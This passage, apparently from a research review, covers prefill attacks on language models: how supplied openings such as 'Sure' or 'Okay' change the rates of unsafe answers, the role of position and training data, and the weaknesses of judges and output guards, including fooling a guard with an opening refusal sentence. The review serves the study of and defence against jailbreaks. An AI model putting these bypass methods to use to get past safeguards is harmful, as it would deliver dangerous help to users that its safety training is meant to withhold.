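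A model can have a low rate of unsafe answers with a general set of openings and still be vulnerable to prefill. Openings tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised its rate from 32% to 55%. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of requests with a supplied opening.

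Unsafe answers also differed in quality. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the prefilled answers with answers from versions of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. It chose the prefilled answers in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answers in 86% for Qwen3-Next Instruct. Nobody verified that the harmful content was correct, and most requests were for general information, so the success rates don't measure how much practical help an attacker would get.

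### How much of the effect comes from assent

Most of these openings contain more than agreement. An opening that restates the request also sets the topic and makes the model continue from harmful wording. One that begins the content itself can leave the model in the middle of a sentence, where a refusal would hardly be grammatical. Vega and colleagues chose such openings for this reason.

Struppek and colleagues give average success rates for each kind of opening for six recent models, again counting a success if any of five versions worked. A generic offer to help averaged 19.6%, an offer that named the harmful request averaged 47.1%, and the three most effective kinds averaged between 67% and 74%.

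With no opening, the same six models averaged 16.3% for their best five tries in the table above (using the GPT-OSS row with its reasoning left empty). Generic assent therefore added only about 3 percentage points on average, while naming the request added about 31. The true effect of generic assent is probably a little larger, because the figure without an opening comes from the luckiest of 23 groups. The average could also hide a large effect in one model and none in another. In four of the six models, the opening came at the start of the reasoning, where an offer to help may matter less than it would in the answer. Even so, rates near 100% clearly do not measure the effect of a bare "Sure".

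One kind of opening, which expressed agreement in a language other than English, was especially effective on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking. This result can't show whether agreement is more effective in some languages than in others, because the opening also switched language partway through the conversation. A proper comparison would translate the request too, and test each language with and without the opening.

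To measure the effect of agreement alone, an experiment would need to compare openings that restate the request without agreeing to it with openings of the same length that agree without restating it. One-word openings come closer to the second kind.

The best opening also varies from model to model. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried several openings on a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. With one opening, Qwen complied with 98% of the requests, compared with slightly over 60% for the next best opening. The same opening was much less effective on Llama and Gemma. An opening that explicitly accepted the request worked better on Llama than on Qwen. The measured effect of assent could therefore be large or small depending on which opening and model are tested.

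### Models that do not write from left to right

An ordinary language model writes its answer in order, from the first word to the last. The opening might therefore matter because it is written early, because it stands at the start of the answer, or both. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate these effects. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every position and fixes some of them, anywhere in the answer. Each prediction takes into account the whole answer so far, including words that come later in the text.

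Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tested base and assistant versions of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on StrongREJECT. Before generation began, they inserted either an affirmative sentence that promised a list of steps or a short refusal into the 128-token answer, varying its position. The table gives the percentage of answers that a version of Llama Guard judged unsafe.

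| Model and inserted sentence | None | At the start | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA assistant, affirmative | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream assistant, affirmative | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

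This design has two advantages over most prefill experiments. The affirmative sentence promised steps but didn't name the harmful request, so the experiment is closer to a test of agreement alone. The design also controls for the effect of inserting any text. When a refusal was inserted in the same places, neither assistant's unsafe rate exceeded 2%, so the increase must be due to the meaning of the affirmative sentence.

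Position clearly matters, because the affirmative sentence was in place from the beginning of generation in every case, yet its effect fell steeply as it moved away from the start of the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that words fixed early in generation also matter wherever they stand in the answer. The LLaDA results support this, with an unsafe rate of 30% even when the sentence came three quarters of the way through. The evidence from the Dream assistant is much weaker. When the sentence was placed in the middle of the answer or later, the unsafe rate was 5.1%, compared with 1.9% without the sentence, a difference of about ten requests.

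Some of the decline may also come from the length limit. A sentence inserted at token 96 leaves at most 32 tokens for that sentence and the rest of the answer, which may be too few for harmful instructions. In one published example, an assistant's answer began with an apology, then turned harmful after the inserted sentence. With less room after that sentence, such an answer would more often be judged safe. Tests with longer answers would show whether position matters as much as the table suggests.

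A second experiment varied the step at which the team intervened. At the chosen step, they checked whether a refusal word such as "sorry" was the model's most likely token at any blank position, and if so fixed it there. Doing this at the earliest steps reduced unsafe answers in the base models, but the benefit had mostly gone after about step 8. The assistants showed a similar pattern, with the benefit fading by around steps 16 to 32.

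This evidence about timing is weaker than the table's evidence about position. The team could fix a refusal word only where the model already favoured one, and different answers may have met this condition at step 2 and step 32. The word's position could also vary. Inserting the same sentence in the same place at different steps would better separate the effect of timing from that of position.

The team also tracked refusal words among the models' candidates, whether or not the models wrote them. In the LLaDA assistant, a refusal signal appeared in 98% of unsafe answers and in all safe ones. But the model wrote a refusal word in only 4% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones, and the signal lasted an average of 7 steps in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. Dream's results were similar. Unsafe answers here seem to come less from a missing refusal signal than from one that fades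 before the model writes a refusal. But the team only observed the signal and did not intervene on it, so something else could have both made the answers unsafe and caused the fading.

### Openings a model would almost never write

A model would hardly ever produce some of the most effective openings itself. With the best kind of opening, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-2507 Instruct model gave unsafe answers to 88% of the ClearHarm requests. When it wrote its own openings, only one of the 179 requests drew an unsafe answer in 115 tries, so it must rarely write openings of that kind.

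If the model had a 1% chance of writing such an opening itself on each try, and followed half of those openings with an unsafe answer, about 44% of the requests would have received at least one unsafe answer, but only 0.6% did. The model must therefore write such openings far less than 1% of the time on most of these requests, so a defence against them would matter mainly where attackers can prefill the answer.

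A method called GCG instead tries to get the model to write an affirmative opening itself, by searching for text to add to the request that makes such an opening more likely. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that GCG did about as well as no attack on Llama and Gemma, and that even their least effective supplied opening did far better than GCG on all three models. The hard part was getting the model to start a harmful answer, since it often continued when the start was written for it.

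Prefilling can also understate the effect of assent if the model would be unlikely to write the opening itself. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that models may reject openings too unlike their usual style, which would explain why the best opening differs between models. If so, a stilted "Sure" could have less effect than the phrase the model would naturally use. So could a literal translation of "Sure" in a language where the model normally begins its answers another way. A small effect could then mean either that the model is safer in that language or that the translation is unnatural.

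## Experiments on openings of one to three tokens

The supplied openings that work best against assistants usually both agree to the harmful request and name it, so experiments with them show little about the effect of agreement alone. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by using openings as short as a single "Okay". Besides tests on mathematics, their paper includes a safety study and a series of training experiments that help explain how such a small word can have any effect.

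### The same word with opposite results

The safety study used the base model Olmo-3-7B and XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. The team wrote each prompt as a user's message, put the opening at the start of the assistant's reply and generated eight answers. WildGuard, a model trained to judge such exchanges, labeled each answer as a refusal or not and, separately, as harmful or not. The table gives percentages of answers.

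| Supplied opening | Refused, unsafe prompts | Refused, safe prompts | Harmful, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| "Okay" | 38.2 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
| "Okay," | 38.3 | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Blank line, then "Okay" | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Blank line, then "Okay," | 81.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Blank line, then "Sure," | 17.7 | 3.6 | 56.5 |
| Blank line, then "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |

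"Okay" on its own raised the share of harmful answers from 27.3% to 42.5%. Putting a full stop and a blank line before it cut the share to 0.2%, or about three answers in 1,600. The comma made almost no difference. With the blank-line version, the model also refused more of the unsafe prompts and slightly fewer of the safe ones than it did with no opening. The apology made the model refuse nearly everything, including 89% of the safe prompts.

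The combination of the blank line and "Okay" nearly eliminated harmful answers. The blank line alone can't explain this, because "Sure," after a blank line produced the highest rate of harmful answers in the table. Without the blank line, "Sure," behaved much like plain "Okay,".

The two versions of "Okay" led to very different texts. After the plain version, answers averaged about 140 tokens. In a published example, the model went straight into harmful instructions. Given the Python prompt, it wrote "Okay," and then repeated the user's question, as if it were the user's turn. After the blank-line version, answers averaged about 600 tokens and read like the text a reasoning model produces before its reply. The model described the user's request and discussed how to respond. It called one unsafe prompt "a serious and illegal question" and refused it in all eight answers. This deliberation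 may have kept the answers safe, but the study did not test that separately.

WildGuard judged the supplied opening along with the rest of the answer, so the words "I'm sorry" may have made it more likely to label the answer a refusal. This can't explain the contrast between the two versions of "Okay", since WildGuard judged the same word in both. Its harmful label also covers answers that only start to help or only repeat the request, so 42% overstates how often the model gave usable help. The limit of 1,024 tokens doesn't explain the 0.2%. Fewer than 6% of answers to unsafe prompts reached it, so the model usually had room to finish deliberating and then help.

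### What the contrast rules out

"Okay" did not raise the harmful rate in both positions, so its dictionary meaning of agreeing to a request can't be the whole cause of harmful help.

Assent may still matter, because "okay" has at least two uses in English. It can accept a request or introduce thinking aloud, as in "Okay, let's see". Olmo-3-7B seems to treat the word as acceptance directly after the assistant's label and as thinking aloud after a blank line. "Sure" seldom introduces thinking aloud, and it made harmful answers more likely in both positions. The results fit the narrower claim that an opening makes harmful help more likely when similar openings usually come before help in the training text.

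The two versions of "Okay" are also different tokens, because one follows a space and the other starts a line, and a model can learn different continuations for each. The difference barely mattered in mathematics, where both versions led to careful reasoning and brought accuracy to roughly 75%, but only one version led to careful reasoning on unsafe prompts. The effect of the opening therefore depends on the request as well as on the tokens around the word.

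Random text did not have the same benefit. On mathematics problems, ten openings of randomly chosen tokens, half of them after a blank line, gave accuracies between 27% and 47%. An unusual opening is therefore not enough to make the model reason well.

### How a word acquires its effect

Wang and colleagues attribute these effects to associations in the training data. Developers often finish training a base model on a smaller, selected mix of text, a stage called mid-training. Olmo's mid-training mix contains 148,607 reasoning traces, in which other models work through problems step by step, and 82.5% of them begin with "Okay". This suggests that "Okay" leads to reasoning because it so often came before reasoning in training, but this correlation can't prove it.

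The team therefore trained the model again on three versions of the data. The first was the original mix. In the second, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere. In the third, "Okay," also replaced the label "Question:" in a collection of short questions and answers. All three runs started from the same checkpoint and used 10 billion tokens in the same order. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, when each word is placed after a blank line.

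| Supplied word | Original mix | "Okay" replaced by "Chicken" | Also "Question:" replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After training on the original mix, a model that had to start with "Chicken" invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to" and solved the problem it had been given. It still used the word to mean a bird or a food in ordinary sentences. The edits also raised accuracy with no opening, but by far too little to account for the change with "Chicken".

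The third run shows that training can also overwrite an association. "Okay" led the model to make up an unrelated question and answer it, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The only change was in what followed the word in part of the training text, while its English meaning stayed the same. If affirmative words work the same way, the effect of a translated "Sure" would depend on the model's training text in that language.

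In the second run, "Okay" kept its effect even though the word no longer appeared in mid-training. It had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had probably learned the association from earlier text. However, the probability that the model would itself write "Okay" after a blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million.

Replacing "Alright" with "Duck" gave a similar result in Olmo and in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. When the team trained Olmo on the full mix of 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 77%, compared with 18% in a model trained on unedited data. The method also worked on instructions. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" was about as useful as "Think step by step".

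One result from SmolLM3 closely resembles the split in the safety study. The edit to the training data that tied "Okay" to questions gave the word very different effects depending on the text just before it. Accuracy was 2.4% when "Okay" followed a blank line and 25% when it followed the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The edited data put questions after "Okay" only at the start of paragraphs. The team had also replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" after the marker, yet "Okay" still led to reasoning there.

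The effect of "Hmm" is harder to explain by frequency. It opened only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet on the original mix it worked about as well as "Okay". The model may have learned its use from earlier text, or it may treat words with similar uses alike. In the second case, meaning could still matter, because a model that has learned what follows "Okay" might continue the same way after a related word. The experiments show that training data can create or redirect an effect, but they don't show that a word needs frequent pairings of its own to have an effect.

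Evidence from chat models also suggests that even a meaningless opening can affect safety. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding one meaningless character before the answer made six of eight open chat models give more harmful answers. They traced the effect to what usually follows that character in training text.

### Traces of the training text in the activations

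If an opening works by association, the model's activations after it should resemble its activations on the associated kind of training text. To test this, Wang and colleagues recorded activations from thousands of training documents at one of the model's later layers. They then found the ten recorded activations most similar to the model's activation at each of several positions throughout each generated answer, and noted what kinds of documents they came from.

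All the closest matches at the blank-line "Okay" came from reasoning traces, but only 11% to 16% did for the rest of the answer. For plain "Okay", the share was 25% at the word and 4% afterwards, about the same as for "Sure,". The apology moved the activations towards training documents that contain refusals.

These differences match the behaviour, but they don't establish its cause. The method is also imprecise. It correctly identified the source of the training passages themselves 64% of the time. Activations can also shift towards documents about how to reason even when the model's reasoning fails. In mathematics, the opening "Problem" produced this shift, but only 6.3% of the answers were correct. In the published example, the model restated the task and listed some steps but never calculated anything.

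### Why the start of the answer matters most

An association could operate anywhere in an answer, so the team also inserted "Okay" at the start of later paragraphs. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy in mathematics from 38% to about 70%. Inserting it in the third to sixth gave accuracy between 23% and 30%, worse than with no insertion. The word always moved the activations towards those of reasoning traces at first, but the shift lasted only when the word came in the first two paragraphs. By the third paragraph, the text already written seems to have more influence than the word.

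Reinforcement learning also acted mainly on the start of the answer. To test how much of its benefit came from the opening, Wang and colleagues had one model begin the answer and another take over two tokens after the first blank line.

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | Trained with reinforcement learning | 43.7 |
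| Trained with reinforcement learning | Trained with reinforcement learning | 75.1 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | Base | 77.7 |

The opening accounted for almost all of the improvement. The trained model did little better than the base model when it continued an opening from the base model, and the base model did very well when it continued one from the trained model. In another test, editing a single weight matrix so that the base model itself produced a blank line and "Okay" at the start also recovered most of the gain.

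The result resembles shallow safety alignment, but the training here rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems and did not involve refusal. It shows that changing the first few tokens can be enough to transform the rest of an answer, but not that safety training works this way.

### Refusal in base models

Olmo-3-7B, which had not been trained as an assistant, refused 56% of the unsafe prompts when no opening was supplied. This conflicts with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but the two studies prompted the models differently. The 2024 paper gave base models only the instruction, whereas Wang and colleagues labelled the speakers as user and assistant, which makes a model more likely to continue as an assistant would.

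Base models can also learn refusals from their training text. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's training sources with paragraphs that begin with phrases like "I cannot" or "As an AI". Such text would explain why an apology leads so reliably to a refusal, just as "Okay" leads to reasoning. The 2024 paper found that harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, activate the refusal direction in base models. This direction is a pattern in the activations that promotes refusal in assistants, so safety training seems to use something base models already have.

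Some developers deliberately put refusals into the early training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested two versions of a method that adds regular safety reflections to the training text. The two versions cut a base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9% and 1.0%. This result is direct evidence that early training data can change a base model's safety, but it doesn't show whether the change happens through the first words of the answer.

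### Other models, and assistants

Wang and colleagues tested their edited models on mathematics and code but not on refusal, which is the biggest gap in the association account. A natural next step would be to give the unsafe prompts to the model that had learned "Chicken" as a start for reasoning. If "Chicken" after a blank line reduced harmful answers as much as "Okay" did, that would be strong evidence that the same association explains the safety result.

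The protective effect of "Okay" also did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models. "Okay" after a blank line made them refuse fewer unsafe prompts, although "Sure" and "I'm sorry" had much the same effects as in Olmo. Starting every answer with "Okay" as a defence could therefore reduce refusals in some models. The effect of "Sure" looks more general because it appeared in all three models.

"Sure" is also more relevant than "Okay" to ordinary use, because the base model Olmo-3-7B might well open with it unaided. On a separate set of 100 unsafe prompts, "Sure" was among the model's three most likely openings, while neither version of "Okay" was in the top 20.

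The team found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics, and the best one reached only 2% accuracy. This may reflect different training data, as the association account would predict, but the test suited this model poorly, because the software could not read a final answer in 94% of its answers without an opening. When the prompt included worked examples, accuracy rose to 19%, and every opening the team tried lowered it.

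Assistants matter more for safety, but Wang and colleagues tested openings on them only in mathematics, where the effects were small. Starting with "Okay" raised the accuracy of Olmo's assistant version from 92.1% to 93.7%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 84.2% to 91.7% with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy didn't change. These models already did well without the opening, which left their scores little room to rise, so the effect on refusal could be much larger.

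*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that six affirmative openings of different lengths cut small assistants' refusals of harmful requests from 100% to between 0% and 37%. The effect of the shortest opening seems to have been the easiest to reverse. When the experimenter strengthened the model's internal signal for harm during the early part of the answer, 86% of answers that began with "Sure," became or remained refusals, compared with at most 12% of answers that began with a long promise of a detailed guide.

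Two control openings help to separate the effect of agreement from that of topic. One introduced a fun fact without expressing agreement and also left very few refusals, so an opening can prevent a refusal without agreeing to the request. The other agreed to write a poem and produced no harmful instructions, whereas an affirmative opening that named no topic produced them in 47% of answers. Agreeing to something else therefore doesn't lead to harm, but this control is less informative than it looks because it also gave the model a different task.

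The study then tested whether the openings work by defeating a safety mechanism. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through a process called attention, and the experimenter blocked attention to the opening during the first part of the answer. In a base model with no safety training, this cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left the rate at 64%. A larger base model gave similar results. Since these models had no safety training to defeat, most of the opening's influence must come from the way language models ordinarily continue text. Safety training also had an effect. When attention to the opening was blocked in the assistant version, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusing words as in the base model.

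## Openings that models choose themselves

Prefill experiments can't show how often a model itself chooses an affirmative opening when replying to a harmful request. No published study seems to report both that frequency and how often answers are unsafe after affirmative and other openings, either in English or by language. Several studies from 2026 provide some of this evidence, mostly as a by-product of research on other questions.

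### How refusals and unsafe answers begin

Models rarely begin a refusal as if they were going to help. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 8,512 refusals from seven open assistants, each set to always choose the most likely next token. Only 31 (0.36%) opened with apparent compliance and later explicitly declined. Another 29 opened that way and never explicitly declined, but the judges still counted them as refusals. Three models produced all but one of the 31, and in 29 of the 31 the model declined before giving any of the requested content. In a typical example, the model offers to help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews.

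The 0.36% is the share of refusals that open affirmatively, so it doesn't measure how often a "Sure" ends in a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and about three of those refusals open affirmatively. If 50 of the other 100 answers also open affirmatively, 3 of the 53 affirmative openings, or 6%, lead to a refusal. If only three of the other answers do, half lead to a refusal. Not every non-refusing answer is harmful, either. When Wang and colleagues gave the base model Olmo-3-7B unsafe prompts with no supplied opening, a judge model rated only 62% of the non-refusing answers as harmful.

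Models usually begin a refusal with a different word than they use when they answer a reworded version of the same request. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired harmful requests that a model refused with reworded versions that got past its safety training. The two responses began with the same word in 10.0% of 1,018 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and in 5.5% of 1,504 pairs for Gemma 2 2B.

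This makes the first word a useful sign of the outcome, at least for attacks of this kind. But Kumar and Ahuja only checked whether the words matched, so we don't know how many of the answered versions began with "Sure". The reworded prompts may also have required a particular format, which would change the first word whether or not the model complied.

The matching pairs were concentrated in a few methods of rewording. A program that sorted answers by their first word would misclassify two published cases. In one, the model refused in its first sentence and then introduced a second, compliant answer with "Sure". In the other, both answers began with "I", which was a pronoun in the refusal and a Roman numeral in the harmful answer.

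In one large collection, unsafe answers seldom start with safe text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard, a small model that reads another model's answer as it appears and can stop it when it turns harmful. The guard's main training set contains 144,721 unsafe answers, each marked with the point where the harm begins. Only 3,122 of them (2.2%) have any safe text before that point, so few open with an apology, a warning or a restatement of the question before giving harmful help.

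The 2.2% figure is weak evidence about affirmative openings, because the marks show where the harm is in an answer, not what kind of opening the answer has. An answer that starts "Sure, here is the recipe" could count as harmful from its first token if the recipe is for something dangerous. The figure also depends heavily on which models wrote the answers. Lenin and colleagues used a mixture of models, and the compliant harmful answers came from those with reduced safety tuning, which tend to start answering straight away. An ordinary assistant that gives in only occasionally may hedge more first, so 2.2% is not a good estimate for assistants in general.

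### Judges that decide from the request

The same training set also taught the guard to rely too heavily on the request. Nearly every unsafe example was harmful from its first token, so a guard could score well while ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and its median first alarm on the unsafe answers came 40 tokens before the harm began.

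To correct this, the team trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more answers, with safe and unsafe answers matched by request. About half of the unsafe ones began with safe text. The team then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. The average F1 score on six English benchmarks, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

A study of the openings that models choose themselves would need a judge to decide which answers are unsafe. If the judge based its verdict only on the request, it would rate a "Sure" answer and an "I'm sorry" answer to the same request equally, hiding any real difference between them. Across many requests, it could even make refusals look more dangerous than agreement, because models refuse most often when a request sounds harmful.

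A judge can also rely too much on the opening. An attacker could get harmful text past an earlier model in the HaloGuard line by starting the text with one refusal sentence. In a study of openings, a judge with that weakness would make answers that open with a refusal look safer than they are. The matched pairs are a good way to check for both problems, and a comparison between languages would need them in each language.

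### A "Yes" after a harmless prompt

Judging an answer by the request also misses harm that the user didn't ask for. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) studied 1,250 English prompts that trained annotators had written to cover four kinds of harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated the prompts and answers separately on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

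The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases and more severe in 3.2% (40 cases). In 32 of those 40, the prompt was rated 0 for every kind of harm. These 32 made up 23% of the 141 answers rated above 0 for at least one kind.

One of them begins with "Yes, that's correct." The prompt was a statement that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model went on to describe how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and annotators gave the answer a 2 for violence. Only three answers to safe prompts reached that level, and none reached 3.

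This example is weak evidence that a "Yes" leads to harm. The word confirmed a true statement, and the prompt hadn't asked for help with anything. An encyclopedia article would include similar details, and an answer that began "The thumbscrew was" might well have included them too. Hu and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which six models answered 600 public prompts and a GPT-5 grader rated the results. They note that some of the apparent increases in harm came from accurate historical or educational answers.

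A list of affirmative words can't distinguish agreeing with a statement from agreeing to a request. "Yes, that's true" and "Yes, I'll help" begin with the same token, but only the second is unsafe compliance when the request is harmful. The same problem would arise in other languages, though some may use different words for the two kinds of agreement.

### When the first word is the answer

"Yes" can be a complete answer to a yes-or-no question. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and they aren't, "Yes" is dangerous by itself. In such cases, what makes a model choose the word matters more than what the model writes after it.

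A detail of phrasing that has nothing to do with the facts can be part of the cause. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and told them to reply only "Yes" or "No". Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The table shows how often the models agreed, as an average percentage.

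| Form of the question | Neutral question | Statement ending in "right?" | Statement ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Luna is the better choice, with only Luna named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, with both names given | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Whether to go with Luna | 71 | 54 | 75 |

In all three forms, nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". This may partly reflect meaning, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better. When users said they had settled on Luna before asking the neutral question, agreement was 24 percentage points higher than when they asked the question alone. That remark and "right?" both show what the user wants to hear, but on average the remark raised agreement and "right?" lowered it.

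Models have also changed over time. When the question named only one option, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more with "right?" than with the neutral question, while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less. Part of the older models' agreement seems to have come from a tendency to write "Yes". When Parikh replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters A and B, the extra agreement that "right?" produced fell from 16 points to zero in Qwen-2.5-72B and from 24 to 6 in Phi-4. But 48 of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less with "right?" still did so with letters.

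Parikh also tested four open models at successive stages of training. None of the base versions agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four finished assistants did, by 10 to 28 points. Assistant training can therefore change when a model says "Yes", even on questions unrelated to safety.

The experiment used harmless questions with one-word answers, so it can't show whether a "Yes" makes later text unsafe. It also couldn't distinguish a "No" from a refusal to answer. Its results are still a reason to keep the phrasing constant when counting affirmative openings in studies of harmful requests. This is difficult across languages, because a translated tag such as "right?" may sound more or less confident than the original.

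When a model does continue after "Yes" or "No", a wrong first word can lead to further errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often answered wrongly at once and then justified the answer with false claims, such as incorrect factors for a prime number. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. For the prime numbers the wrong first word was "No", so openings that aren't affirmative can also lead to further errors.

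Newer models often start an answer by affirming a false statement and then push back against it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The user asked for study resources or academic papers about the statement, without asking whether it was true. In 29.4% of the answers, the model both affirmed the statement and pushed back against it. The affirmation tended to come first, in more than one language.

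This is the closest thing to a multilingual study of affirmative openings that models choose themselves, but it relates only indirectly to safety because the errors were academic. It also counted praise, such as calling a statement insightful, as affirmation. The affirmation came before the correction, but not necessarily in the first few words. The 29.4% is not the share of affirming starts that a model went on to correct.

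A second test in the same study comes closer to showing that an opening affects whether a model corrects a user's mistake. The researchers placed "Wait a minute", or its translation, at the start of the model's output. Both the English and the translated phrases could make the models push back more often, although some models then also disputed more true statements.

A correction that follows an affirmation may also have little effect on some readers. In an experiment with 300 people, English and German speakers reliably lowered their belief in a false statement only when the answer refuted it explicitly and without affirmation. Chinese speakers did so only when the answer affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. If readers responded to safety advice the same way, an answer that began with "Yes" and ended with a warning could still mislead some of them.

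### When the request explains both the "Yes" and the harm

Even a complete count of spontaneous openings could mislead if it pooled different requests. Suppose a model answers each of two harmful requests 100 times, and its opening word has no effect on whether the answer is harmful. It misclassifies the first request as harmless, opens with "Sure" half the time, and gives harmful help in 80% of answers. It correctly classifies the second as harmful, opens with "Sure" once, and has a 2% chance of giving harmful help. In the combined results, about 78% of the answers that begin with "Sure" are unsafe, compared with 28% of the others.

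There is good evidence that the request largely determines whether a model refuses. Howard and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When comparing a random refused prompt with a random answered one, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time in all seven models. This is consistent with a common cause for the opening and the rest of the answer, but also with a chain in which the request determines the opening and the opening determines the rest.

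Repeated answers to the same request are more informative because the model's opening then varies by chance. Howard and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt at each of three sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. The table shows the results, as percentages of answers, for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,019 harmful prompts that it refused when it always chose the most likely token.

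| Kind of answer | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5 | 61.7 | 47.3 |
| Refusal with a softer stock phrase | 12.9 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Acknowledges the user, then declines | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Refusal in other words | 6.5 | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| Coherent answer without a refusal | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Garbled or unclassified | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

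Between the lowest and highest temperatures, standard refusing openings fell by 25 points, but answers without a refusal rose by only about 2. When the model didn't open with its usual "I'm sorry", it mostly refused in other words. This counts against the idea that safety depends on one fixed phrase. It doesn't show what would happen after a spontaneous "Sure", because most of the replacement openings were refusals too. A higher temperature also affects every later token, so the small rise may not come from the openings.

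The risk is larger over several tries. Over ten tries per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, models gave at least one coherent, refusal-free answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they normally refused, depending on the model.

Researchers could group these repeated answers to each request by their first words and compare how often the answers in each group are unsafe. This would come close to a proper experiment on spontaneous openings, because the request stays the same. Averaging the differences over many requests would estimate the effect of the openings that the model actually writes. Repeating this with the same requests in several languages would also show how often the model opens affirmatively in each.

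The main obstacle is that affirmative openings to harmful requests can be very rare. If 1% of a model's answers to a request open this way, 1,000 answers would include only about ten. Researchers could instead collect the affirmative openings that do appear, calculate their probabilities from the model's predictions, and prefill each one many times. Since the model's continuation doesn't depend on who wrote the opening, this would measure the same effect with far fewer answers.

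## Refusal measured inside the model, in English and other languages

A model's activations at the end of the prompt largely predict whether it will refuse, so researchers can measure how strongly a request in any language pushes it towards refusal before it starts to answer. They can also change the activations and see whether the answer changes. This gives evidence about causes, which counting openings can't provide.

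### The refusal direction

At each token and each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

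r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The result is a vector from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. The team computed these vectors at many layers and at several tokens, all in the part of the template between the user's instruction and the model's answer. They kept the vector with the greatest effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour.

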